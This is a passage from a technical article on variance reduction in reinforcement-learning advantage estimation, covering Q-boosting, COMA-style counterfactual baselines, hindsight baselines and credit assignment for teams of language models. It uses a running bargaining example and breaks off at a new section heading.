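The estimator replaces the ordinary residual with one measured from the move actually made:

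$$\delta^+_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - Q(s_t, a_t)$$

$$\hat A_t = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t) + \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta^+_{t+l}$$

In GAE, the residual at the second player's turn compares the result with the prediction made before that player moved. Here, the residual compares it with the prediction made once the move is known. In matching pennies, a match gives a reward of +1, which the critic already predicted, so the residual is zero and heads always scores 0.

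The bargaining example works the same way if chance draws the buyer's type after the seller's message. The timing of the draw makes no difference to a seller that can't tell the types apart. With an exact critic, careless play then scores −0.75 and careful play +0.75 whatever the buyer's type, even at $\lambda = 1$.

Now suppose the critic wrongly predicts that a tough buyer will pay 54 after a disclosure. The critic then values disclosure at 6 points and the starting position at 5.75. At $\lambda = 1$, careless play scores +0.25 with a generous buyer and −3.75 with a tough one, while careful play always scores −0.25. The average update is still −0.375. The variance is 0.75, compared with 2.28 for GAE with a perfect critic, because the critic's error has replaced the luck and is smaller.

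Fan and Farina prove that at $\lambda = 1$, the estimator gives the correct average update with any critic, provided the episodes come from the current policies. They also prove that with a sufficiently accurate $Q$-critic, the estimator has a smaller mean squared error than GAE at the same $\lambda$ whenever GAE would still have noise from later moves even with an exact critic.

The requirement that the critic be "sufficiently accurate" is strict, because the bound applies to its largest error on any move in any state. In the bargaining example at $\lambda = 1$, their formula guarantees an improvement after a careless message if the error is below 1 point, and after a careful one if it is below 0.375. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the faulty critic above beats GAE overall with an error of 4 points. Practitioners can't use the theorem to determine whether a trained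 critic is good enough. The theorem also doesn't guarantee an unbiased update at $\lambda = 0.95$, the value Fan and Farina used, or that training will converge.

Schulman and colleagues considered and rejected a $Q$-critic in 2015. A state value is easier to learn because it has fewer inputs, and they expected an advantage computed directly as $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ to have too much bias. Q-boosting addresses the bias by adding the residuals back, but a $Q$-critic is still harder to learn.

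In *Direct Advantage Estimation*, Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021) pursued a similar goal by learning advantages directly. Their method finds the set of action effects that best accounts for the differences between returns, while requiring the effects to average to zero in every state. It outperformed GAE in most of the single-agent environments tested. The method subtracts the effects of the agent's own later actions but not those of chance events, so in the bargaining example, where the seller acts only once, the buyer's luck would remain in the data it learns from.

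### Results in games

Fan and Farina combined Q-boosting with PPO to make Variance-Reduced Policy Optimization (VRPO). They first tested it on three games small enough to compute exploitability exactly. Exploitability is the average amount that players could gain by switching, one at a time, to the best possible reply. The games were Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. In all three games, VRPO's exploitability was more than 15% lower than that of any of four competing methods. Each round of training took 4% to 9% longer than with MAPPO, a version of PPO whose critic receives every player's private information.

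A sweep over $\lambda$ supports their explanation. These are the exploitability figures for hidden-move tic-tac-toe, where lower is better and IPPO is a version of PPO whose critic receives only one player's information:

| $\lambda$ | VRPO | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.090 | 0.106 | 0.220 |
| 0.9 | 0.094 | 0.117 | 0.126 |
| 0.95 | 0.090 | 0.117 | 0.120 |
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.116 | 0.126 |

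MAPPO does best at $\lambda = 0$, where GAE ignores all later moves, and this also holds in the other two games. IPPO does worst at $\lambda = 0$, presumably because its critic has less information and is too inaccurate to rely on alone. VRPO's performance barely changes with $\lambda$, as expected if it has already removed the noise that $\lambda$ controls.

The 15% margin is less secure because it depends partly on the strength of a penalty that keeps policies random. VRPO does best at the shared setting of 0.1 in every game, but the competing methods nearly always do better at 0.05. With each method at its best tested setting, VRPO's lead over the strongest competitor is about 14% in tic-tac-toe, 9% in Hex and 3% in Liar's Dice, where the lead is within the margin of error.

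VRPO also did well in two much larger games. One is Dou Dizhu, a Chinese card game in which one player, the landlord, faces two allied peasants. Trained on final scores alone, VRPO overtook PerfectDou, the previous best program, after about 40% as many training steps as PerfectDou had needed. With about as much training as PerfectDou, it won by an average of 0.152 ± 0.004 points per deal over 100,000 deals, where a basic win is worth 2 points to the landlord or 1 to each peasant. This shows that VRPO works at this scale. However, PerfectDou was built separately and differs from VRPO in more than its advantage estimates, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from Q-boosting.

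In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, VRPO played a million hands against Slumbot, a strong poker program, and won 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. Always folding would lose 750. If the 19 is one standard error, as in Fan and Farina's Dou Dizhu results, the gain is only 1.7 standard errors above zero, and they don't call it a decisive win. The result is still notable because VRPO doesn't search ahead during play. Poker involves so much luck that a million hands were not enough to settle which program was better.

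### From card games to dialogue

Q-boosting needs a list of possible moves to average over. Fan and Farina kept the lists short by splitting complicated moves into smaller ones, which cut the maximum in Dou Dizhu from 27,472 options to 35 per step. The maximum in poker was 16. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so exact averaging one token at a time is conceivable. But a bargaining move is usually a whole message, and there are too many messages a buyer might send to list them all.

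Sampling is the obvious substitute, and Fan and Farina suggest it for games with continuous actions. A trainer could sample several alternative replies to the same message from the simulated buyer, have the critic value each one, and use the average. With an exact critic, four sampled replies would leave a quarter of the luck in the bargaining example. Each sampled reply requires an extra call to the buyer model and another to the critic, which for dialogue must itself be a language model.

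The points in the conversation where the critic makes its predictions also matter. *Turn-PPO* (2025) applies a learned critic once per turn instead of once per token, and *VETTA* (2026) combines estimates at both levels. Per-turn values suit negotiation, where the meaningful choices are whole messages. But if the critic's next prediction comes only after the buyer has replied, the first residual already includes the buyer's luck. The careless sale at 58 would then score +3.25 at any $\lambda$.

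Token-by-token estimates have a different problem, because messages are long. With $\lambda = 0.99$, the residual that contains the actual reward has a weight of about 0.00004 for a token 1,000 steps earlier, so the critic's opinion decides almost everything. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, found that this setting made training unstable on a small set of mathematics problems. Two changes to the critic helped, namely limiting its predictions to the possible range of rewards and training it on final rewards instead of its own later predictions. They also adjusted $\lambda$ to the response length $L$:

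$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

With $\alpha = 0.4$, the final residual has a weight of about 8% in the first token's advantage estimate, regardless of response length. The model learned the training problems fastest with a fixed $\lambda = 0.99$, but its accuracy on new problems then fell. Setting $\lambda = 1$ avoided that decline but slowed learning. Adjusting $\lambda$ for response length gave the best compromise.

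Fan and Farina's critic also receives every player's hidden information. A trainer can easily supply this in a simulated negotiation, where the trainer sets the buyer's reservation price, but not in one with human counterparts. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, show that the critic can use any signal that depends only on the hidden state, rather than the whole state, without biasing the policy gradient. For language models, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, require the extra information to be independent of the token being scored, given the conversation so far. The buyer's reservation price meets this condition because it was fixed in advance, but the buyer's next reply doesn't, because the seller's words may have caused it.

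Venkatraman and colleagues tested such critics with a 4-billion-parameter model. The largest gain came in Sudoku, where the model filled in one cell per turn and the critic could see the finished grid. Negotiation also runs over many turns toward a result that depends on hidden facts, so it might benefit in the same way, though they did not test it. In a small test, Qi and colleagues saw a risk in giving the critic the reference answers, because accuracy on new problems rose faster but also peaked and declined sooner.

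Fan and Farina's experiments all use zero-sum games and self-play. The proof of their theorem doesn't require one player's gain to be another's loss, so the estimator should work in bargaining too, where both sides lose if talks fail. Their measure of success, low exploitability, suits bargaining less well, because it protects against the worst possible opponent, while a seller wants a high average payoff against the buyers it will actually meet. When nine in ten training buyers are generous, even a perfect $Q$-critic would score disclosure at +0.25 and probing at −0.25.

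## Counterfactual baselines

A value baseline penalizes a careful seller who gets 54 from a tough buyer, because it compares the sale with the average over all buyers. A counterfactual baseline is fairer because it compares the sale with what the seller could have earned from the same buyer. It averages the results of the agent's possible actions, with the other players' actions held fixed.

### Difference rewards

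The idea comes from research on large teams of cooperating programs. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), asked how to reward each member so that the whole team does well. The obvious scheme, rewarding every member according to the team's total result, gives them all the right goal, but in a large team each member's own effect is hard to distinguish from everyone else's. Wolpert and Tumer compare this to stock options, which motivate people better in small companies than in large ones, where employees can hardly tell how their work affects the share price.

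A difference reward keeps the goal and removes much of the noise. Let $G$ be the team's result, $a_i$ the action of member $i$, and $a_{-i}$ the actions of everyone else. Member $i$ receives

$$D_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i})$$

where $c_i$ is a default action. The member can't affect the second term, so anything it does to raise $D_i$ raises $G$ by the same amount. One possible default is to do nothing. The reward is then the difference between the real team and one in which, as *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* puts it, the member "had never existed". Wolpert and Tumer call this family of rewards the "wonderful life utility", after Frank Capra's film.

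The variance of the update depends heavily on the choice of default. In the running example, the seller's points stand in for the team's result, and the buyer's type stands in for the other player's action. If the default is to walk away, the seller would have earned 0 from either buyer, so subtracting this baseline changes nothing and the variance stays at 7.92. If the default is careful play, a careless sale scores +1 with a generous buyer and −4 with a tough one, a careful sale always scores 0, and the variance falls to 0.92.

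Wolpert and Tumer found that a default close to the member's average behavior usually works much better than a default of doing nothing. Under mild approximations, the best quantity to subtract is the average result over the member's possible actions, given what the others did. They call the resulting reward the "aristocrat utility". Its definition is circular because the average depends on how often the member takes each action, and those frequencies change as soon as the member starts learning from the reward. Wolpert and Tumer mostly avoided this problem by using a fixed default instead.

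### COMA

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, turned the average into a baseline for policy gradients. Their method, COMA, trains each agent with the advantage

$$A_i(s, a) = Q(s, a) - \sum_{a'_i} \pi_i(a'_i \mid h_i)\, Q\big(s, (a'_i, a_{-i})\big)$$

Here $a$ is the joint action of all the agents, $Q(s,a)$ is the return that the critic predicts for it, and $h_i$ is what agent $i$ has observed. The sum runs over every action $a'_i$ that agent $i$ could have taken, with the other agents' actions $a_{-i}$ held fixed, and weights each predicted return by the agent's probability of taking that action.

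The circularity does not bias the update. For any given $a_{-i}$, the baseline is the same whichever action agent $i$ takes, so its average contribution to the update is zero, even though its value shifts as the policy changes. The proof repeats the one for ordinary baselines for each combination of the other agents' actions. It requires those actions to be independent of agent $i$'s action, given the situation, as they are when all agents act at the same time.

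In the running example, the buyer's type plays the part of the other player's fixed choice. A seller that plays carelessly half the time averages 7.5 with a generous buyer and 2 with a tough one, which gives these advantages:

| | Generous buyer (baseline 7.5) | Tough buyer (baseline 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Careless seller | +0.5 | −2 |
| Careful seller | −0.5 | +2 |

The careful sale to a tough buyer now scores +2 instead of −0.75, and the careless sale at 58 scores +0.5 instead of +3.25. The average update is still −0.375, but its variance falls from 2.28 to 0.39. Averaging over about three sales, instead of 16, now reduces the noise to the size of the true update.

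Some noise remains because the better action depends on the buyer, and the baseline removes only the buyer effects that both actions share. Disclosure earns a point more from a generous buyer, so each sale to one moves the seller toward carelessness by 0.25, while each sale to a tough buyer moves it the other way by 1. The baseline also can't correct an unrepresentative mix of buyers, and neither can any other.

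### The critic and the StarCraft experiment

Calculating Wolpert and Tumer's rewards requires working out what would have happened under a different action. Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on battles in the video game StarCraft, where replaying a moment with one action changed isn't practical. COMA instead uses its critic to estimate how the other action would have turned out.

A critic with one output for every joint action would be impractically large, since five agents with ten actions each would require 100,000 outputs. COMA's critic instead takes the other agents' actions as inputs and has one output for each action of the agent being evaluated. It therefore needs only ten outputs, and a single pass through the network gives all the values the formula needs. COMA uses the critic only during training, and each agent acts on its own observations during play.

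Each agent controlled one unit and could see only as far as its weapon could reach. This made the game much harder. A simple hand-written rule, which told units to advance and concentrate their fire, won 98% of five-marine battles with a full view and 66% with the restricted one. All units on a team received the same reward, based mainly on damage dealt and taken, with bonuses for kills and for winning. The opponent was the game's built-in AI. Foerster and colleagues trained each method 35 times per scenario and report these average win rates, in percent:

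| Units on each side | COMA | Same kind of critic, value baseline | Critic for the state value only | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 87 | 83 | 83 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 81 | 71 | 67 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 82 | 76 | 65 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 47 | 39 | 36 | 63 |

Agents that learned independently, with no shared critic, did worse still, at 63% or less in every scenario. The second column is the fairest test of the counterfactual baseline, because those agents also had a critic for joint actions but subtracted the state value $V(s)$. COMA leads them by 4 to 10 points. The 95% confidence intervals overlap in all but the wraith scenario, though a lead in all four is unlikely to be chance. Holding teammates' actions fixed may not explain the whole lead, because the other agents learned $Q$ and $V$ separately, while COMA computes its baseline from $Q$, so some of the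 errors in COMA's critic may cancel. In the mixed battle, COMA's average was still well below the hand-written rule's.

*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes COMA as very influential but no longer widely used, because newer methods tend to outperform it.

### How much noise other agents add

*Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen et al., 2021) calculates how much noise other agents' exploration adds to an agent's gradient estimate. It compares two estimates that have the same average, both with exact critics and no baseline. One multiplies the gradient term by $Q(s,a)$, the value of all the agents' actions together. The other uses $Q_i(s,a_i)$, the value of the agent's own action averaged over what the others might do. The first estimate is noisier because $Q(s,a)$ also varies with the other agents' actions.

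To measure the difference, they add the agents' actions one at a time and record how much each changes the expected result. The changes sum to the joint advantage, and their variances also add up. This leads to the bound

$$\mathrm{Var}[g_{\text{joint}}] - \mathrm{Var}[g_{\text{own}}] \;\le\; \frac{B_i^2}{1-\gamma^2} \sum_{j \ne i} \epsilon_j^2 \;\le\; (n-1)\,\frac{(\epsilon B_i)^2}{1-\gamma^2}$$

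where $n$ is the number of agents, $\gamma$ is the discount, and $B_i$ is the largest size the gradient of the agent's log-probability can have. Each $\epsilon_j$ is the most that one action by agent $j$ can raise or lower the expected result relative to that agent's average action, and $\epsilon$ is the largest of them. The extra noise can therefore grow in proportion to the number of other agents. In the running example, which has one decision and one other player, the two variances are 7.92 and 5.64. The difference is 2.28, and the bound, without the discount factor, is 4.

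With COMA's baseline, the bound becomes $(\epsilon_i B_i)^2/(1-\gamma^2)$. It no longer includes the number of agents or the effects of the other agents' actions, only the effect of the agent's own actions. This matters most in large teams. With a single buyer, the baseline removes only that buyer's share of the noise.

The comparison favors COMA somewhat, because the estimate based on $Q_i$ has no baseline. With the usual value baseline, that estimate would have zero variance in the running example, as GAE does with $\lambda = 0$ and an exact critic, while COMA's variance is 0.39. Amato similarly argues that joint critics in general often make updates noisier, because the learning agent has to average out the information about other agents. However, their predictions can be more stable while the other agents are still learning.

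### The least noisy baseline

Kuba and colleagues also derive the baseline that minimizes variance among those that depend only on the situation and the other agents' actions:

$$b^*(s, a_{-i}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{a_i}\!\left[\, Q(s, a_{-i}, a_i)\, \lVert \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s) \rVert^2 \right]}{\mathbb{E}_{a_i}\!\left[\, \lVert \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s) \rVert^2 \right]}$$

This baseline also averages over the agent's own actions, but it gives more weight to actions with large gradients, which tend to be the rare ones. When the seller chooses each action half the time, it gives the same values as COMA, 7.5 and 2. The two baselines differ once the seller favors one action.

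Suppose the seller is careless 90% of the time and has a tough buyer. COMA's baseline is 0.4, close to the 0 that disclosure earns. A careless sale then gives an update of only −0.04 and a careful one −3.24, so the seller learns almost nothing from its usual mistake, and most of the correction comes from rare careful sales. With the optimal baseline of 3.6, either kind of sale gives an update of −0.36, the correct average for this buyer, so the seller can learn that disclosure is bad while still disclosing nearly every time.

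Kuba and colleagues illustrate the same effect with three actions that have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and values of 2, 1 and 100. COMA subtracts 11.7, which gives a variance of 1,015. Subtracting the optimal baseline of about 43.7 reduces the variance by about a third, to 673.

Computing the full gradient for every possible action would be slow in a large network, so they use only the gradient at the policy's output layer. They added this version to COMA and a multi-agent form of PPO, and report better results in StarCraft and on simulated robots with several controllers. The effect on noise varied widely. In one StarCraft scenario, the standard deviation of the gradient's size fell by two-thirds. On a hopping robot it fell by 3%, which is within the margin of error.

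### Errors in the critic

COMA uses its critic to compute the baseline and also replaces the actual return with the critic's prediction $Q(s,a)$, so a wrong critic can bias the average update. Suppose again that the critic expects a tough buyer to pay 54 after a disclosure. Both actions then seem to earn 4 points from that buyer, so neither gets credit or blame. Only the generous buyers still affect the update, and its average becomes +0.125, toward carelessness.

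The bias disappears, and the average returns to −0.375, if the seller uses its real result and takes only the baseline from the faulty critic. The variance is 0.89, which is more than with a perfect critic but well below the 2.28 of a perfect value baseline. Foerster and colleagues prove that COMA converges to a locally optimal policy, but the proof assumes a critic of a special form that matches the policy, and an ordinary neural network may not have that form.

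Amato identifies another source of bias in the original COMA critic, which receives the true state of the game but not the full history of what the agents have observed. Amato calls this incorrect when agents can't see everything. In a standard test problem, a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and the agents can open a door or listen for the tiger first. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so a critic that receives only the tiger's location assigns no value to listening, and the agents learn to open a door without listening. A critic could undervalue a seller's questions for the same reason, because asking about a buyer's needs doesn't change the buyer's type. Giving the critic both the hidden state and the history fixes the problem, and according to Amato such critics often perform best.

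### The dispute over action-dependent baselines

Around 2017, several research groups proposed baselines that depend on the agent's own action as well as the situation. Such a baseline would normally bias the update, so these methods add back a correction:

$$\hat g = \big(\hat A - \phi(s,a)\big)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) + \nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[\phi(s,a)\big]$$

The groups reported large gains, but *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker et al., 2018) found that these gains did not come from unbiased noise reduction.

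"The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning" splits the variance of the update into three parts, which come from the situations the agent meets, the action it samples, and what happens afterwards. A baseline that depends on the agent's own action can reduce only the second part. On simulated robots, an ordinary value baseline had already made that part small compared with the noise from later events. When the researchers used GAE to reduce that noise, a perfect action-dependent baseline would have helped, but a learned one was no better than a learned value baseline.

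The discrepancy came from the published code. The code for one method, Q-Prop, rescaled the main term but not the correction, which introduced a bias that happened to help. When both terms were rescaled, Q-Prop did no better than the standard method it was meant to improve. Another group had reported reducing the variance by up to six orders of magnitude. Tucker and colleagues traced this to a poorly trained value function, and adding a plain state-dependent baseline gave a comparable reduction.

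The running example is consistent with their analysis. If the seller subtracts 4 from careless results and 5.5 from careful ones, and adds the correction, the variance is 2.28. The value baseline gives the same variance because neither baseline contains any information about the buyer.

COMA's baseline depends on the other agents' actions but not on the agent's own, so these findings don't count directly against it. The baseline reduces noise that Tucker and colleagues attribute to later events in their decomposition. But their practical lessons still apply. A learned baseline can be far worse than the ideal one, and a new baseline should be compared with a well-trained value function. In their experiments, improving the value function helped more than making the baseline depend on the action.

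### Separate rewards and replies

COMA assumes that all agents share one reward, but a buyer and a seller have different rewards. The baseline is valid without this assumption because the proof holds for any reward agent $i$ receives. Each side needs its own critic, as in the 2017 method for mixed cooperative and competitive games mentioned earlier. In the running example, a shared reward couldn't teach the seller to bargain, because every deal creates the same total surplus of 10, so careless and careful play would always score the same.

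The order of moves causes more difficulty, because units in StarCraft act simultaneously but a buyer replies to what the seller has just written. Suppose a trainer held that reply fixed when computing the baseline. If a tough buyer had agreed to pay 50, every other message the seller might have sent would also lead to a sale at 50. The baseline would equal the result in every episode, so all the advantages would be zero and the seller would learn nothing. The proof doesn't apply here because the buyer's reply depends on the seller's action.

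As with the hidden information given to a critic, the trainer should hold fixed only what was settled before the seller wrote, such as the buyer's type, and let the replies vary. COMA already does this for later moves, because $Q$ averages over everything that happens after the current step. But when the parties in a negotiation strictly take turns, nobody else acts at the same time as the seller, so COMA has no simultaneous action to hold fixed. The baselines of 7.5 and 2 are then the state values that a critic would predict if it knew the buyer's type. For bargaining, the benefit comes from giving the critic this hidden information, not from COMA's formula. The next section covers baselines that also use later events, which need more care.

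### Actions too numerous to list

COMA's baseline sums over every action the agent could have taken, which is impossible when the actions are steering angles or sentences. *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control* (Huang, prepared for a 2027 conference) returns to difference rewards but draws the default action at random from the agent's past actions, so the default changes as the agent's behavior does.

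Huang tested the method, SAFE, on groups of simulated cars driving close together toward oncoming obstacles. With three cars and two obstacles, the cars collided in 6.7% of cases under SAFE and 99.3% under COMA. But COMA had to choose among five coarse commands, such as changing lane, while SAFE controlled the steering angle directly. SAFE also did better than a version of COMA that steered continuously and sampled alternative actions. Each result comes from only three training runs.

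Huang reports that a single default action works better than the average over 30 or more sampled actions, which is puzzling because averaging should help when the values are accurate. In the running example, one randomly drawn past action gives a variance of 0.92, while the average over both actions gives 0.39. Huang argues that sampled actions can bias the gradient because the critic has had little training on them. However, errors in a baseline don't bias the average update if the alternatives are drawn independently of the action taken. Poor predictions for the action taken could bias it, so the critic may still be the cause.

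### Teams of language models

Several methods from 2026 apply counterfactual credit to language models that work together on a task. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares the team's result with the result when one model is removed. In tests on mathematics problems, where one model worked through the problem and another wrote the solution, this often improved accuracy, but the gains varied between models and datasets. Removing a model is the "never existed" default again. In bargaining, there is no sale without the seller, so the method would subtract 0 and leave the noise unchanged. *COSAC* (2026) needs less computation because it divides the team's result into a sum of contributions from each agent without running any new episodes.

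Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, replace a single message and rerun everything after it. Their method, C3, works as follows:

1. The team completes an episode, and the trainer records everything that each model read and wrote.
2. At a chosen message, the trainer returns to the record up to that point and samples several alternative messages from the same model.
3. The other models continue from each alternative to the end, often several times, and the trainer averages the results.
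4. Each alternative's advantage is its own average minus the average of the other alternatives.

Later messages can change in response to the new one, so the method avoids the problem of fixed replies. It also needs no critic. If the record contains everything that affects what follows, the advantages are correct on average, and the only error is sampling noise.

Chen and colleagues checked the estimates on a two-model team that solved mathematics problems, using 16 fresh continuations of each alternative as a reference. With four continuations, C3's ranking of the alternatives had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference. Two such references had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so C3 had little room to improve. A critic trained on the same episodes reached only 0.29, and two or four times as much training data did not close the gap. This suggests that COMA's critic would work poorly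 if applied directly to dialogue, at least with this amount of data.

They then trained the team with eight episodes' worth of sampling per problem. Accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark was 82.8% with C3, 74.5% with a method that gives every message in an episode the same score, and 69.3% with MAPPO. On GSM8K, an easier benchmark, all three scored within half a point of each other. These runs limited each message to 512 tokens. C3's advantage looks smaller with a limit of 2,048, where C3 gained 2.26 points over the untrained model across four benchmarks and MAPPO gained 1.17, though each method had only one training run. C3 also used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO, because it regenerates only the messages after the one being studied.

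Credit is harder to measure for early messages in long chains. Chen and colleagues split the continuations of each opening message into two halves and checked whether both ranked the alternatives in the same order. The correlation between the halves was 0.64 for a chain of two models, 0.15 for five and 0.01 for ten. It fell mainly because the choice of opening message made less difference to the final result in longer chains, though the noise also increased somewhat. A trainer can reduce the noise by running more continuations, but this takes more computation. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists the computation required as C3's main limitation, since it grows with the length of the episode and the number of messages.

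Chen and colleagues tested only cooperative teams with checkable answers, but the same procedure could train a seller against a simulated buyer. The trainer would have to save the buyer's type and private instructions along with the conversation, so that every alternative message goes to the same buyer. The trainer could instead draw a new buyer for each continuation. This would also give the right average if the draw reflects what the conversation has already revealed, but it would bring back much of the luck. With a human buyer, the trainer can't return to an earlier point in the conversation.

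## Subtracting luck with hindsight, control variates and repeated deals

A trainer who can't rerun a negotiation can still estimate afterwards how much of the result was luck, and subtract it. Poker researchers have done this for about twenty years to tell good players from lucky ones. The same method works in training, as long as the trainer subtracts only what the agent's own conduct didn't cause.

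### Splitting a result into skill and luck

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, treat chance as the moves of a player called nature, as Fan and Farina do. After each of the agent's actions, nature picks the next situation according to the environment's probabilities. Nature's moves then have advantages, like the agent's.

In terms of the state value $V$, the agent's advantage is

$$A_t = r_t + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t\right] - V(s_t)$$

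Nature's advantage compares the situation that followed with the average over those that could have followed:

$$B_t = V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\left[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t\right]$$

In the sum $A_t + \gamma B_t$ the two averages cancel, which leaves $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. This is the temporal-difference residual that GAE uses. Adding up the discounted residuals over an episode cancels every $V$ except the first, so

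$$G = V(s_0) + \sum_t \gamma^t A_t + \sum_t \gamma^{t+1} B_t$$

The return is the expected result, plus the agent's advantages (skill), plus nature's advantages (luck). This holds exactly in every episode, not only on average. For the seller that plays carelessly half the time:

| Sale | Expected | Skill | Luck | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless, generous buyer | 4.75 | −0.75 | +4 | 8 |
| Careless, tough buyer | 4.75 | −0.75 | −4 | 0 |
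| Careful, generous buyer | 4.75 | +0.75 | +1.5 | 7 |
| Careful, tough buyer | 4.75 | +0.75 | −1.5 | 4 |

Luck accounts for 94% of the variance in these results, but only 78% by Sakib's definition. The difference is the interaction between the seller's play and the buyer's type, which counts as luck or skill depending on the order of moves. The table treats the buyer's type as a move that nature makes after the seller's message, so the interaction counts as luck. If nature draws the buyer first and $V$ can depend on the type, luck is +2.75 or −2.75 whatever the seller does, and its share is 78%. The skill values are then +0.5, −2, −0.5 and +2, the same as the advantages from COMA's baseline. Both versions add up to the same results and favor careful play equally on average, so even this small example has no single answer to how much of a sale was luck.

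### Learning the luck term

All three functions are unknown in practice, so Pan and Schölkopf train a network to estimate them together by making the two sides of the identity match as closely as possible on recorded episodes. Two constraints stop the network from shifting credit freely between skill and luck. The agent's advantages must average zero over the actions its policy might take, and nature's must average zero over the situations that might follow. Pan and Schölkopf prove that the true functions are the only exact solution if the recordings cover every possible transition. The recordings can come from any policy, including older versions of the agent's own.

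This extends Direct Advantage Estimation, the 2021 method that removed the effects of the agent's own later actions but left chance events in the data. The new constraint is hard to enforce because it requires the probability of each thing the environment might do next. Pan and Schölkopf approximate these probabilities with a second network, which sorts each transition into one of 16 categories and learns how likely each category is. This raised training time from about 2 hours to about 15.

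They tested the method on five simplified Atari games, with 20 training runs per setting. These are average scores in the three games whose transitions are random, for agents that learned from 32-step stretches of earlier play:

| Game | Neither term | Skill term only | Skill and luck terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2.0 | 215 | 269 |
| Freeway | 8.2 | 58.8 | 62.9 |
| Seaquest | 4.0 | 822 | 1,225 |

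Most of the improvement comes from the skill term, and the luck term adds between 7% and 49%. The luck term should make no difference in Breakout and Space Invaders, the two games without random transitions. It had no effect beyond the margin of error in Breakout, but it raised the score in Space Invaders from 12,560 to 14,970. Pan and Schölkopf suggest this is because Space Invaders looks random to an agent that can't see the game's full state.

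### An opponent in nature's place

The derivation also works when the next move is an opponent's. As long as the opponent's policy is fixed, each possible reply has a probability, and the advantage of a reply is the expected result after it minus the average over all possible replies. An episode with several players then has one sum of advantages for each player and one for chance. For example, when a buyer chooses to settle at 58, the price counts as luck for the seller.

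The split between luck and skill depends on which opponents the averages cover. If nine in ten buyers are generous and the seller still plays carelessly half the time, a careless sale at 58 contains only 0.8 points of luck, because the averages already cover mostly generous buyers. The disclosure then counts as skill.

### Baselines that use later information

A value baseline uses only what the agent knew when it acted. *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) shows that a baseline can also use later events that the agent didn't influence. In the paper's simplest example, the agent assigns incoming jobs to one of two servers and tries to keep waiting times short. If a burst of large jobs arrives just after a decision, the return is poor even if the decision was sensible. The baseline therefore uses the whole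 sequence of later arrivals as well as the current queues.

The proof is the same as for COMA's baseline, with the input sequence in place of the other agents' actions. In the server example, the variance of the policy gradient was 50 times lower with this baseline than with a value baseline, and the trained agent earned 33% more reward in testing. On three simulated robots that faced random wind, unstable ground or a moving target, the gains in reward on new input sequences ranged from 25% to a tripling.

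Learning such a baseline is harder than learning a state value. Mao and colleagues first tried a network that took in the whole input sequence, without significant improvement. They had more success running several episodes with the same sequence. Half of the episodes adjust the baseline that scores the other half, then the halves swap, so no episode affects its own baseline. A trainer could do the same with simulated buyers by running several negotiations with each one. The baselines would approach 7.5 for generous buyers and 2 for tough ones.

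Sometimes nobody knows in advance which later facts matter. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who is learning soccer and joins a game with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan is excellent and wins the match. A reward for winning reinforces Alice's mistakes. An ordinary baseline doesn't prevent this, because before the match Alice could only assume that Megan was average. Megan's skill is known afterwards, and the baseline can include it because Alice did not cause it. That baseline would have predicted the win, leaving almost no credit for Alice's play.

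Let $x$ be what the agent knew and $\Phi$ the hindsight information. Mesnard and colleagues prove that $G - V(x, \Phi)$ gives the correct average update if $\Phi$ is independent of the agent's action given $x$. The mean square of $G - V(x, \Phi)$ is also never larger than that of $G - V(x)$.

Their method learns $\Phi$ from the complete episode. One network extracts information that helps predict the return, and a second network predicts the agent's action from that information. The first network is penalized if the second predicts the action better than the policy's own probabilities do. ESPER uses similar adversarial training to find its labels, but it removes information about chance rather than about the action.

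In one test, an agent must pick up a key in the first room to open a door in the third, for a reward of 1. In between, it collects ten apples. In each episode, every apple is worth either 1 or 10, at random, so the total reward is weak evidence of whether the agent picked up the key. A standard actor-critic method took about 3 billion steps to reach the point where it opened the door 80% of the time, and the hindsight method reached that rate much sooner. When apples were always worth 1, both methods solved the task.

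In a simpler test, the agent had to match a number. The hindsight method performed well when the reward was very noisy but worse when there was almost no noise, because information about the action leaked into the baseline and the method attributed some of the agent's own effect to chance. With a weaker penalty for leakage, performance fell dramatically. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to "learned helplessness", since an agent that attributes every result to chance has no reason to prefer any action.

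### When the agent earned the generosity

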